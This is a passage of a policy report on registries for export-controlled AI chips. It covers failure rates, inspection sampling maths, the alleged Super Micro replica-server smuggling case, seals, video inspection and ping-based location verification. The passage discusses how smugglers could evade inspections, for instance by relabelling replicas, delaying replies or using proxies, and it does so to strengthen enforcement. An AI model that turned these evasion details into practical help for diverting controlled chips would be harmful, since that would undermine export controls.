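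Hardware failures will make even a count of whole chips inexact. CNAS noted in 2023 that there were no public figures for how often export-controlled AI chips fail under heavy use, and tried to estimate the rate from other data. Nvidia's specification for the A100 implied an annual failure rate of 0.92%. However, a study of Titan, an older American supercomputer, had found a rate of about 28%, and Titan's GPUs had lasted only about a fifth as long between failures as specified. Applying the same factor of five to the A100 gave an annual rate of about 5%.

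| Source of the rate | Failures per year | In a facility with 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| A100 specification | 0.92% | 92 |
| Consumer graphics cards | 2.5% | 250 |
| CNAS's estimate for the A100 in heavy use | About 5% | About 500 |
| Titan | About 28% | About 2,800 |

The 5% figure is a guess based on one machine with much older GPUs, and newer chips could be better or worse. Even at the manufacturer's rate, there would be several times as many failures as the sixteen chips missing in the example. The imaginary data centre sent 148 chips for repair or scrap, about 1.4% of its average stock, which is a fairly low rate. At 5%, it would have had more than 500 failures, and paperwork mistakes on only 3% of them could account for all sixteen missing chips.

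Repairs cause mistakes in the registry because the operator often gets a different chip back. A technician may record the failed GPU's removal but not the replacement's arrival, or the other way round. If the operator records neither, the registry will have the right total but list the wrong chip. If the replacement arrives a month before the operator sends back the failed GPU, the site will hold both for that month.

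Large operators keep spare GPUs on a shelf so that they can replace failures quickly. A software inventory will not find these spares because they have no power, and it may miss a dead GPU that is still in its server. An inspector who counts by hand could find both, but might not know about a storeroom across town. The status field should therefore distinguish chips in service, failed chips and spares, and the operator should declare every storeroom as part of a facility.

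It would be better to allow no permanent unexplained losses, but give the operator a few weeks to find missing chips or correct the records, than to tolerate a small percentage of losses. Most honest mistakes would be resolved in that time, for example when a failed GPU is at the repair centre, which can confirm its serial number. With an allowance of 0.5% a year, the data centre in the example could lose 57 chips, enough to fill seven servers, without explanation, and a smuggler who knew the allowance could take that many.

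### Who would report, and to whom

The published proposals mostly agree on what a registry should contain. They differ more on who would have to report, the smallest transfer covered, and who would keep the record.

Cheng (2024), in *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, a report for Convergence Analysis, would start registration with the manufacturers. Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market for high-end AI chips, so BIS could register nearly all new ones by dealing with two or three American companies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the duty on chip owners and data-centre operators, and rates such a registry as feasible in less than a year. It also proposes a separate register of data centres, including some that have no AI chips yet but could house them later. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global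 Regime for Compute Governance*, want a registry as part of a "pause button" that could halt large AI training runs worldwide. Their database would also record each holder's intended use of the chips.

| Proposal | Who reports | What it covers | Who keeps the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS (2023) | Exporters and chip owners | Exported controlled chips, with a possible exemption from inspection for purchases of eight or fewer | BIS |
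| Sastry and colleagues (2024) | Producers, sellers and resellers | New, cutting-edge chips bound for AI supercomputers | An international registry |
| Convergence Analysis (2024) | Manufacturers, then companies that transfer chips | High-end AI chips | BIS |
| Grunewald and Fist (2025) | The owner before the transfer | Transfers with a foreign element, above 100 items in three months | BIS |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) | Owners and operators | AI chips, plus data centres that might have to register above 1 megawatt | A central regulator |
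| Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) | Manufacturers and later holders | Chips above a performance threshold | A new international body |

Grunewald and Fist expect smaller distributors to file their reports by hand, but the draft's threshold of 100 items in three months would exempt some of them. They calculate from news reports that the average Chinese vendor of smuggled GPUs sells about 200 a year, or 50 a quarter. A foreign reseller who supplied only one such vendor would never have to file a report. The draft also doesn't explain whether an eight-GPU server counts as one item or eight. If it counts as one, a reseller could sell 800 GPUs a quarter without reporting them.

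The threshold would still catch larger deals, such as the order for 2,400 H100s that one smuggler reportedly handled. It would also catch the earlier sale of a big batch to a distributor, so BIS would at least have the serial numbers. But once the distributor began selling in small lots, the registry would no longer show where the chips went, which would help smugglers.

The 2023 proposal's limit of eight chips is less risky, because it would exempt small buyers from inspection while keeping their chips in the registry. CNAS suggested that the exemption should last only as long as small purchases remained a small part of the market. Somebody who wanted 1,000 chips could buy eight through each of 125 companies, but the registry would list all 125, and an analyst might notice that they shared an address or a freight company.

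A one-megawatt threshold for buildings corresponds to about 1,000 H100s, so many smaller sites would not have to register as data centres. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers a developer who trains a model across many scattered sites to avoid attention. This is less efficient than using one big cluster, so the developer needs more chips in total, and these are harder to hide from a registry that tracks chips. This is a good reason to register chips as well as buildings, but it depends on the registry covering a large fraction of all chips, and many of those sold before registration began could be missing from it.

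The proposals also differ on how much BIS could do without new powers. Grunewald and Fist think it could require reports under its existing authority and budget by extending rules like the one that already requires reports on exports of thermal imaging cameras. A foreign reseller who failed to report would break American export rules and could lose access to more chips. Cheng thinks American companies would be easy to cover, but requiring reports on transfers between foreign companies would take a drastic expansion of the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies American export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. He expects allies to object. Grunewald and Fist's registry depends heavily on reports of those foreign transfers, because diversion usually happens after the chips have left the first buyer.

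The record-keeping itself would be fairly cheap. CNAS estimated that BIS could set up a registry and start checking it with some of its existing inspectors for less than $1 million. Larger sellers probably track most of the information already and could automate their reports.

### What a blockchain would add

Some proposals would put the records on a blockchain, a ledger that several parties keep copies of. Each batch of entries includes a short code calculated from the batch before it. If somebody alters an old entry, the codes no longer match, and anyone with an unaltered copy can find the change.

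Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that chipmakers could log each batch of wafers on a tamper-proof ledger, perhaps a blockchain, so that inspectors could compare the entries with the factory's output and shipping data. They also suggest giving individual chips blockchain-based serial numbers that governments could follow across borders.

A shared ledger would protect past entries well. If a distributor signed for 256 servers in March, it couldn't delete the receipt in September when investigators asked where the servers were. A corrupt registry official couldn't quietly delete it either, unless the keepers of the other copies agreed.

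But a blockchain cannot show whether an entry was true when it was made. If the distributor reports that the servers are in Johor while they are on a ship to China, every copy of the ledger will contain the same false address. The same goes for a copied serial number or a destruction report for a working chip. Al Ramiah and colleagues would therefore have inspectors audit the facilities and compare entries with the fab's production logs, customs and shipping documents, and large computing companies' purchase records. These checks would find the same false entries in an ordinary database.

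The permanent record has some value once a check has exposed a lie, because the company that signed the false entry cannot later claim to have reported something else. BIS could get most of this benefit without a blockchain by requiring signed reports and giving an outside auditor a daily hash of the database, a short code that would no longer match if the records were changed. A shared ledger makes more sense for an international registry, where the governments supplying the records may not trust whoever keeps them.

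## Checking the registry by inspecting a facility

An inspector can check a registry's entries by visiting the facility and comparing the hardware with the record. Avellar considers on-site inspections effective, but so labour-intensive and costly that they suit high-risk exports better than routine use. BIS could send its own officers, require the exporter to inspect, or use accredited outside auditors, although no accreditation system exists yet. In each case, a few people would have a few days to inspect a building that might hold ten thousand accelerators.

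### The order of an inspection

Auditors who count stock in warehouses face many of the same problems, and chip inspectors could copy much of their procedure.

The inspector first gives the operator notice. Long notice may be unavoidable if the inspector needs a visa or the host government's consent, but it gives a dishonest operator time to bring in hardware or prepare replicas. A regulator could reduce this problem by announcing the visit in advance without saying which site will be inspected. An operator with six sites might learn on Monday that inspectors are coming on Thursday, but not find out which site they want to see until Thursday morning.

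On arrival, the inspectors need access to every room where chips could be, including the spares store and the loading dock. They also need to see inside boxes, which Nvidia's staff could not do on the visit connected with Megaspeed. The operator can reasonably escort the inspectors and cover customers' names, but it should not choose their route.

The operator then stops moving hardware and hands over a list of everything on site at that moment, plus anything in transit. Without a fixed cut-off time, the operator could explain any gap by saying the servers left an hour ago. A data centre cannot stop repairs for long, so technicians could keep replacing failed parts as long as the old parts stayed in the building.

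The inspectors select items to check only after the freeze, using random numbers they generate themselves. An operator who knew the selection in advance could make sure those servers were genuine. The inspectors should draw two samples. For the first, they pick entries from the registry and look for the chips in the racks, which can reveal missing chips. For the second, they pick servers on the floor and look up their chips in the registry, which can reveal undeclared chips.

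At each selected server, an inspector reads the number on the chassis, asks a technician to open the machine, and reads the numbers on the boards. If the server is off, the technician turns it on. The inspector then disconnects it from the network, plugs in a laptop and runs attestation on each GPU. The laptop should belong to the inspector, because a program supplied by the operator could display whatever the operator wanted.

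The inspector seals each server after checking it so nobody can swap its contents or present it again in another hall. After checking the whole sample, the team compares its findings with the registry. Some differences will have ordinary explanations, such as a server in the wrong slot or a failed board waiting for collection. The operator should sign the list of differences before the inspectors leave, so it cannot later dispute what they found. If even one server is fake, the team should stop sampling and check everything it can, since the sample was only meant to reveal whether there was a problem.

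### How many items to check

Suppose a facility has N items, of which M are missing or false, and an inspector checks n of them at random. An item could be a chip or a whole server. The chance of finding at least one of the M is:

1 − C(N − M, n) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible samples that contain only good items. For example, an inspector who opens 3 boxes out of 10 can choose them in 120 ways. If 2 boxes are empty, 56 of those ways avoid both, so the chance of finding an empty box is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

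When planning a visit, an inspector will usually start with β, the acceptable chance of missing all the false items, and work out how many checks to make. Each false item has a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample, so the chance that all M stay out is roughly (1 − n/N)^M. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the usual approximation:

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/M))

The table applies this to a facility with 10,000 items and a β of 5%. The sample sizes here and below are original calculations, and the half-hour per check is an assumption.

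| Missing or false items | Checks needed | Working time at half an hour each |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | About 60 | 30 hours |
| 100 | About 295 | 150 hours |
| 10 | About 2,590 | 1,300 hours |
| 1 | 9,500 | 4,750 hours |

Two inspectors could make 60 checks in two days, but 2,590 checks would take a team of eight about a month. Sampling is therefore better suited to finding large-scale diversion than a few missing chips. The number of checks needed depends little on the facility's size if the share of false items stays the same. If 5% are false, about 60 checks are also enough for 100,000 items.

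In the imaginary data centre from the previous section, 16 chips were missing from a book inventory of 11,400. The formula gives a sample of about 1,950 chips. If these were chosen at random, inspectors would have to open about 1,100 of the site's 1,425 servers. Sampling whole servers would be no easier, because if the 16 chips were removed as two complete servers, the formula gives a sample of about 1,100 servers.

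Looking for those two servers directly would be quicker. Inspectors can walk past 1,425 servers in a day and note any empty slots, while a software inventory lists every GPU that is switched on. Inspectors can then use sampling only for the slow checks of whether the machine in a slot is genuine.

A regulator could also spread the checks over several visits. Fourteen checks would give an even chance of finding at least one of 500 false items among 10,000. Four such visits, each with a new random sample, would raise the chance to about 94% with 56 checks in total. Travel would cost more, but the operator would have to keep up the deception for longer without knowing when the next visit would come.

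### The Super Micro case

These calculations assume that an inspector who checks a false item will recognise it. Prosecutors in New York have alleged a smuggling scheme designed to prevent this.

In March 2026, U.S. prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the server maker Super Micro and was a senior executive and board member there. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The company is not a defendant, as it said the same day in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

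*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2026), the main public account of the charges, alleges that Liaw and Chang directed executives of an unnamed Southeast Asian company to order servers as if for its own use. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth between 2024 and 2025. The servers typically went from the United States to Taiwan and then to the company, and a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. *Supermicro's co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the company became one of Super Micro's 15 largest customers.

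The buyer was supposedly storing the servers in Southeast Asia, so the group needed something to show visitors. The U.S. Attorney's Office alleges that the defendants set out thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of Super Micro's machines. Some stood in a rented warehouse for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025. The group allegedly used some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025. Before that inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker allegedly unpacking replicas, using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and putting the replicas back into Super Micro's boxes.

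Setting up the replicas took a good deal of labour. The group allegedly organised a team on site to do it and arranged the team's meals and van transport, according to Gerut (2026) in *Supermicro launches internal probe after cofounder's arrest*.

Super Micro's compliance staff, apparently suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits as the orders grew, according to NonProArchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang allegedly helped the buyer's executives control what auditors could see, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases suggesting that the buyer had enough data-centre space for its servers. One company auditor who should have been on site was allegedly being entertained elsewhere at the buyer's expense,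 according to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). A judge will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial has been delayed until March 2027 (Rubenfeld, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, 2026). Chang had not appeared in court as of October. Sun's plea makes the general account much more credible, but it does not prove the charges against the other two men.

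It is also unclear whether the replicas fooled the Commerce Department. AsiaOne reports an allegation that Sun made false statements to the department's officer during the visit, and the U.S. Attorney's Office describes the staging only as an attempt to pass the inspection. Prosecutors filed the indictment about three months after the visit.

### When a check does not recognise a fake

Suppose 5% of the items in a large facility are false, and an inspector who checks a false item has a 20% chance of recognising it as false. Each check then has a 1% chance of exposing a false item. The chance that n checks expose none is about 0.99^n, which falls to 5% after about 300 checks.

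| q | Checks needed if 5% of items are false |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 60 |
| 0.5 | About 120 |
| 0.2 | About 300 |
| 0.05 | About 1,200 |
| 0 | No number is enough |

If the stickers in the warehouse came from the real servers, an inspector who only read serial numbers would have found the expected number every time. For that check, q was close to zero, so reading another thousand stickers would not have helped. But if nearly every server in the warehouse was a replica, as prosecutors allege, trying to start one chosen at random would probably have exposed the scheme.

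Even a full count can fail if the check is weak. If 10 items out of 10,000 are fake and each check has a 20% chance of catching a fake (q = 0.2), an inspector who checked all 10,000 would still have about an 11% chance of missing every fake. The true chance could be much higher, because this calculation assumes the checks are independent. Replicas made in the same workshop will tend to look alike, and an inspector who accepts the first will probably accept the tenth for the same reason. Adding a different kind of check is therefore better than repeating the same one.

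The next table compares several checks against three kinds of deception.

| Check | Non-working replica with a genuine sticker | Working server with older GPUs and altered software | Server that passes challenges to GPUs elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the outside label | No | No | No |
| Turn the server on | Yes | No | No |
| Read serial numbers through software | Yes | No | No |
| Open the server and examine the boards | Yes | Probably | Probably |
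| Attestation over the network | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attestation with the network disconnected | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Turning on the server would have been enough to expose the replicas in the Super Micro case, but future smugglers could learn from the indictment and use a cheap server that starts normally and reports the right serial numbers. An inspector would then need attestation, or enough knowledge of the hardware to recognise the wrong boards. Opening the server is especially useful for GPUs that are too old for attestation. This check is weaker if somebody has also moved the stickers on the boards, so the inspector should compare the boards with the manufacturer's photographs and not rely on the serial numbers alone.

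Servers in a warehouse are harder to inspect because they are in boxes and there may be nowhere to plug them in. A server with eight GPUs can draw around ten kilowatts at full load, though it needs less to start up. The inspectors could choose a few boxes at random, seal them and accompany them to a data centre with suitable power. This would delay a buyer with a genuine stock of servers by a day or two.

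The buyer might say, perhaps truthfully, that a server that fails to start is broken. But if 5% of genuine servers were broken, the chance that three chosen at random would all fail to start is 1 in 8,000.

Inspectors can also ask why the servers are still in boxes. AI chips lose value quickly as new generations arrive, and few businesses would buy hundreds of millions of dollars' worth and leave them in a warehouse for months. The alleged false leases would have helped to answer this question by making the buyer appear to have somewhere to install the servers. An inspector could test such a lease by visiting the data centre or asking the landlord how much electricity the tenant was using.

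None of these checks would help much if the person making them worked for the smugglers. The alleged "friendly" auditor is a good reason for BIS or the exporter's head office to assign auditors, at short notice and in pairs, instead of letting the sales staff or the customer arrange them. How auditors choose what to examine also matters. According to Gerut, a 2024 review led by Super Micro's board examined 11 export transactions that the company's departing auditor, Ernst & Young, had noted, and found no evidence that anyone had tried to evade export controls. The 11 were not a random sample, so the sampling formula cannot be used to draw conclusions about the company's other exports from that result.

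### What a seal can preserve

A seal lets an inspector see whether anyone has opened a box, cage or door since the last visit. The simplest kind is a numbered label that tears when someone peels it. A stronger kind is a loop of wire or optical fibre that runs through the latch and into a small housing. In one design that nuclear inspectors use, closing the housing cuts some of the fibres at random, and the inspector photographs the resulting pattern of light. If someone cut the loop and fitted a new seal, the pattern would be different.

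Seals work best on hardware that nobody needs to touch. If inspectors verify 500 spare GPUs and seal them in a cage, they can check the seal in a few minutes the next year instead of verifying every GPU again. They would have to record the seal's number and pattern and keep that record away from the operator.

Repairs would soon break many of the seals on running racks. At the 5% annual failure rate that CNAS estimated, a rack of 72 GPUs would have three or four failures a year, and only about one rack in 40 would go a year without a technician needing to open it. Even at Nvidia's specified rate of 0.92%, about half the racks would need opening within a year. Sealing these racks only during the inspection makes more sense, to prevent swaps between the first day and the last.

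A seal can also make an earlier mistake harder to catch. If an auditor in August had sealed the replicas' boxes without opening them, an inspector in December might have trusted those boxes more. The inspector should therefore do the power-on check before applying the seal. The seal must also be harder to move than a serial-number sticker, so any authority buying adhesive seals should probably test whether they can be peeled off intact after heating with a hair dryer.

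### The same hardware at two sites

An operator could declare 2,000 servers at each of two warehouses while owning only 2,000 in total. If inspectors visited the first warehouse on Monday and the second on Thursday, the operator could truck the servers from one to the other between visits, and the inspectors would count 4,000.

The simplest answer is to inspect both warehouses at once. Two teams arrive at the same hour, each orders a freeze, and neither lifts it until both have finished counting. A regulator with only two teams could not inspect an operator's ten sites at once, but it could inspect two chosen at random and order a freeze at the rest. It should also consider which sites are close together, whoever owns them, because two companies with different names could share one stock of servers.

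Attestation makes it much harder to show inspectors the same GPUs at two warehouses, even when the visits are days apart. The registry lists different GPUs at each warehouse, so the operator would have to relabel the servers before the second visit, and the GPUs would still sign with the keys listed for the first warehouse. Simultaneous inspections are therefore most valuable for older chips and for quick visits when inspectors only count machines or read labels.

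In the Super Micro case, replicas were allegedly reused to deceive two inspecting organisations rather than to cover two sites. Super Micro's auditors and the Commerce Department visited four months apart. If auditors routinely gave BIS their photographs and lists of serial numbers, an inspector could check whether a case with the same scratches had appeared earlier under another number. The registry would be a natural place to keep those photographs, along with the date and method of the last check.

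### Inspecting by video

A video inspection costs much less than sending people abroad. Avellar describes a version in which an auditor tells an employee with a camera where to go and what to show. The auditor can ask to see the fourth server in rack 31, have the employee open it, and read the board numbers on the screen. Because nobody has to travel, the auditor can give an hour's notice and repeat the inspection the next month. A second person can also check the recording for things the auditor missed.

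Avellar notes that operators can stage or manipulate a video inspection more easily than a physical visit, and could use AI to create a synthetic feed. A prerecorded video would fail as soon as the auditor asked for something unexpected, but software that generates video in real time might not. The auditor could ask the employee to do things that are difficult to simulate, such as pulling out a particular board, turning it over and holding it next to a handwritten number, but these tests become less reliable as video generation improves.

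An operator may not need AI to fake a video inspection. Replica servers that could fool an inspector in the room would look at least as convincing through a phone camera. The operator could also film in a different building from the one it claims to show, with similar racks and the right company logo on the wall. For a video that shows only labels, q is no higher than for an inspector who reads the labels in person, and probably lower.

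Combining video with attestation is more useful. The auditor can send random challenges to a server's GPUs while the employee unplugs that server on camera, and see whether the signed replies stop. This test is not conclusive, because a confederate watching the same call could switch off the real server in China at the same moment. But the confederate would have to switch off the right server each time the auditor chose one, without a noticeable delay.

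During a physical inspection, auditors could also use video to watch the loading docks of the operator's other warehouses, so they would see whether any trucks leave while a team counts servers in Johor. For routine monitoring, Avellar suggests measuring how quickly chips reply to trusted servers at known locations, and arranging a video or on-site inspection when the results look wrong. This would avoid most of the travel, but chips in boxes cannot reply, so inspectors would still need to visit a warehouse like the one in the Super Micro case and open a few boxes.

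## Checking identity and location remotely

Inspectors might visit a data centre once or twice a year, but a smuggler could empty it in a few days, so a registry also needs a cheap check that someone can run remotely every day. The leading candidate is delay-based location verification, often called ping-based verification, which calculates how far away a chip could be from the time it takes to answer a message. A satellite receiver would be more precise, but GPS signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer.

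### From milliseconds to kilometres

The check relies on a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place. The landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its secret key, as in attestation, and sends it back. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives and then checks the signature.

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, and nothing travels faster. Because the message has to go there and back, each millisecond of round-trip time allows a distance of at most 150 km. Signals in glass fibre move at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so for ordinary internet traffic the figure is about 100 km. If ρ is the round-trip time and v is the speed of the signal, the greatest possible distance is:

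r = ½ × ρ × v

Suppose the registry lists a chip at a data centre in Malaysia, but the chip is in Shanghai, about 3,800 km from a landmark in Kuala Lumpur. The table gives the shortest possible reply time from Shanghai and some other places, using approximate distances.

| Where the chip is | Distance from Kuala Lumpur | Fastest reply at the speed of light | Fastest reply through fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
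| Johor Bahru, Malaysia | 300 km | 2 ms | 3 ms |
| Hainan, China | 1,900 km | 13 ms | 19 ms |
| Shenzhen, China | 2,500 km | 17 ms | 25 ms |
| Shanghai, China | 3,800 km | 25 ms | 38 ms |

The chip in Shanghai cannot reply to the landmark in Kuala Lumpur in under about 25 milliseconds, however good its connection. A reply in 8 milliseconds would place it within 1,200 km of Kuala Lumpur, an area that includes Singapore, Bangkok and Jakarta but not China. To rule out all of China, the landmark should accept only replies that take less than about 12 milliseconds, a limit based on the distance to the island of Hainan, which is much closer than Shanghai.

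Honest chips also have to meet this limit, even though real messages take detours and wait in queues. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016), which describes an earlier version of the method used to check websites, puts the extra delay at the edge of the network at about 5 milliseconds. That leaves 7 milliseconds for the journey and the signature. A chip in Johor Bahru needs at least 3 for the journey, which leaves at most 4 for signing. If signing took 20 milliseconds, every chip in Malaysia would fail unless the landmark subtracted the signing time. Subtracting it is safe only if nobody can sign faster, for example by moving a stolen key to a faster computer.

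Congestion can slow a reply but can't make it arrive faster than the physical limit allows. The landmark can therefore send a hundred challenges and keep the quickest valid reply.

### Why a slow reply proves little

A short round-trip time can prove that a chip is near a landmark, but a long one cannot prove that the chip is far away, because the operator can delay the reply. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence" for this reason. A landmark in Shanghai would be of little use for showing that a chip was outside China, since a smuggler nearby could delay the reply by 40 milliseconds and make the chip appear to be in Malaysia.

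The verifier should therefore ask for proof that the chip is where the registry lists it, and use that entry to choose the landmark and time limit. A reply in 60 milliseconds is ambiguous without a listed location, but it is a failed check if the registry lists the chip in Johor. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that deliberately slowed replies would leave a suspiciously large range of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe. But a bad connection could do the same, so a failed check is a reason to investigate rather than proof of smuggling.

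A simple time limit also avoids some difficult measurement problems. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) identifies two: converting a delay into a distance estimate, and combining estimates from several landmarks to locate the chip. A registry that already has the chip's address only needs to check whether the chip is close enough to one landmark.

Avellar warns that an evader could use dark fibre (spare cable that a company can lease for private use) to make a chip seem closer to a landmark than it is. Because a private line is faster than the usual route, this could distort distance estimates based on typical internet delays, but it would not defeat a limit based on the speed of light. Avellar also warns that anyone who took over a landmark could forge its measurements. Using several landmarks run by different operators would make this harder, because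 a false result from one would probably conflict with the others.

### Why the chip must sign the reply

An ordinary ping shows only that some computer answered. A smuggler could leave a cheap server in Malaysia at the data centre's network address, and it would reply in 3 milliseconds while the GPUs ran in Shanghai. But if the landmark requires a signature made with the chip's own key, the server has to forward the random number to Shanghai and wait at least 25 milliseconds for the signature.

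The landmark must time the signed reply itself. If it timed an ordinary ping and collected the signature separately, the server in Malaysia could answer the ping quickly and get the signature from Shanghai afterwards.

Joseph Hoefer, a government-relations strategist, argued in Tech Policy Press that pings are easy to disable or to route through proxy networks. Timing a signed reply defeats the proxy as long as the key stays in the chip, but an operator can still stop the chip from answering.

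A chip could also measure its own distance from a landmark, but then the landmark has to prove its identity too. Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus told Semiconductor Engineering that the owner of a private data centre could impersonate Google's servers, so that a chip's measurements would wrongly put it 5 milliseconds from one. Landmarks could prevent this by signing their messages. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that such a chip could report that it was in a permitted area without revealing where. It also argues that better physical protection for the chip's key would make location checks much more trustworthy.

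Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida told Semiconductor Engineering that neighbouring machines could also ping each other. If one were removed, the others would detect its absence, but the method does not reveal where the group is. A smuggler would therefore have to move the whole group together, which a landmark check on even a few of the machines might expose.

### What the prototypes have shown

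Researchers have tried the method on Nvidia's H100 using servers rented from Google as landmarks, according to Transformer. Avellar calls this prototype rudimentary. The test suggests that existing chips can use the method without new hardware, but neither account gives its accuracy in kilometres.

Alpay and Alpay give distances for GPUs they rented in the cloud. They used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measurement devices with published positions. One GPU was a B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Of the 169 devices that got a reply from its server, one reported a reply time that was impossibly short for the device's published location, probably because somebody had registered it in the wrong place. The researchers discarded that result.

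| | B200 | V100 (an older Nvidia GPU) |
|---|---|---|
| Devices used | 168 | 167 |
| Distance between estimated and claimed location | Within 44 km | Within 270 km |
| Tightest limit from a single device | 79 km | 298 km |
| False locations rejected | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

The 79 km limit was calculated from a reply that took 0.79 milliseconds, assuming the signal travelled at fibre speed. If an adversary had a faster link, the safe limit would be about 118 km. The V100's result was worse mainly because the nearest reliable device was farther away.

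In another test, the researchers sent messages from a rented GPU's server in Sofia to a smaller set of fixed landmarks. The tightest distance limit was 3,168 km, and they could not rule out that the server was in Reykjavik. A registry would therefore need landmarks close to the data centres it covers.

An error of 270 km is small enough to distinguish Malaysia from China. But Johor Bahru, Malaysia, is across a narrow strait from Singapore, so the method could easily miss a chip's move between the two countries, and it would almost certainly miss a move across town. A registry that lists facilities would still need inspectors to confirm which building a chip is in.

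These tests also involved hosts that were not trying to cheat. The researchers identified each GPU by tiny differences in how quickly its parts reach memory rather than by Nvidia's built-in keys, which lets a customer test a rented GPU without the manufacturer's help. But one scan of the whole B200 took about 2.5 seconds, far too long to fit inside a timed reply, and the network test measured the server's response rather than the GPU's. As Alpay and Alpay describe the test, a proxy could still have answered the network part, although they argue that combining the two measurements stops a proxy from answering for the GPU. A timed signature from the chip's key would be stronger evidence.

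### How a registry should treat silence

A chip cannot respond to a landmark while it is switched off or disconnected from the network, as it would be in a shipping container or warehouse. Avellar notes that diversion during transit would therefore go undetected. This is a serious limitation because smugglers usually divert chips at that stage. In the Super Micro case, the servers that allegedly went to China in unmarked boxes would never have responded to a Malaysian landmark. A legitimate shipment waiting for its data centre to open would not respond either, so a missing response does not prove diversion.

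A registry should record a silent chip as "not verified", without assuming that somebody has diverted it. How long it should wait before asking questions depends on the chip's status:

| Status in the registry | Should the chip answer? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| In transit | No | Ask for a receipt when the expected arrival date passes |
| Delivered but not installed | Not yet | Set a deadline for the first reply, perhaps 60 days |
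| In service | Yes, every day | Try again, then ask the operator for an explanation within a week |
| In service at a declared offline site | No | Inspect on a schedule |
| Spare | No | Count it at an inspection or ask for it back |
| At a repair centre | No | Ask the centre to confirm the serial number |

The deadline for a first reply is the most useful rule against the usual kind of smuggling. A shell company that had sent its servers on to China would soon have to explain why none had come online. An honest buyer with a delayed building could ask for more time and let an inspector open a few boxes.

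Some sites have good reasons to stay offline, such as protecting secret work. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says periodic visits could replace remote checks at these sites. The operator should have to declare a site offline in advance, because otherwise a smuggler whose chips stopped responding could claim they were at an offline site.

Some chips would regularly stop responding because of ordinary failures. Avellar cites a study of an American supercomputing centre that replaced about 0.45% of its A100 and H100 GPUs per year. This is far below CNAS's rough estimate of 5%, but the study covered only 1,056 GPUs. Among a million registered chips, the lower rate would mean about 12 failures a day and the higher one about 137. A computer could match most of these with repair reports and look for patterns in the rest. If eight GPUs stop responding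 together, they are probably in one server, but if a whole hall does, it has more likely lost its connection.

Avellar suggests random return requests for chips that cannot respond to remote checks. BIS would pick serial numbers from a registry and give each chip's owner 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. Staff would check the chip and send it back, and BIS could lend the owner a replacement from a reserve stock. The sampling arithmetic is the same as for inspections, so about 60 requests would probably expose a company that was missing 5% of its chips. The short deadline makes it harder to bring a chip back from China in time, and requiring a well-known courier would create a record of where the parcel was sent from. Embassy staff would need storage space and enough training to recognise a replica or a chip with another chip's serial number.

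### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already sells chips to many of the companies that regulators would like to monitor, and Fleet Intelligence lets it start collecting data from them without waiting for a law. Customers install a program that sends data to a free cloud service run by Nvidia. Nvidia says that the program collects only data about the machines, including their power use, temperature and faults, and cannot change their settings. Customers can inspect the program's source code, view their GPUs by site and download reports that include the results of the integrity checks.

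Nvidia's launch post presents all this as a tool for keeping GPUs running efficiently and does not describe how the service would measure location. An Nvidia official told Reuters that the software would estimate a chip's location from communication delays to Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* (December 2025). CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), which relays an article in The Register, adds that the GPU's built-in certificate is used to sign the data, including the network delay.

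A signed report of the delay is weaker evidence than a timed signature, because whoever controls the server might be able to alter the delay before the GPU signs it. The published accounts do not establish which method Nvidia uses. The service does not attest Hopper chips such as the H100, so for those chips a delay measurement might show only where the server is.

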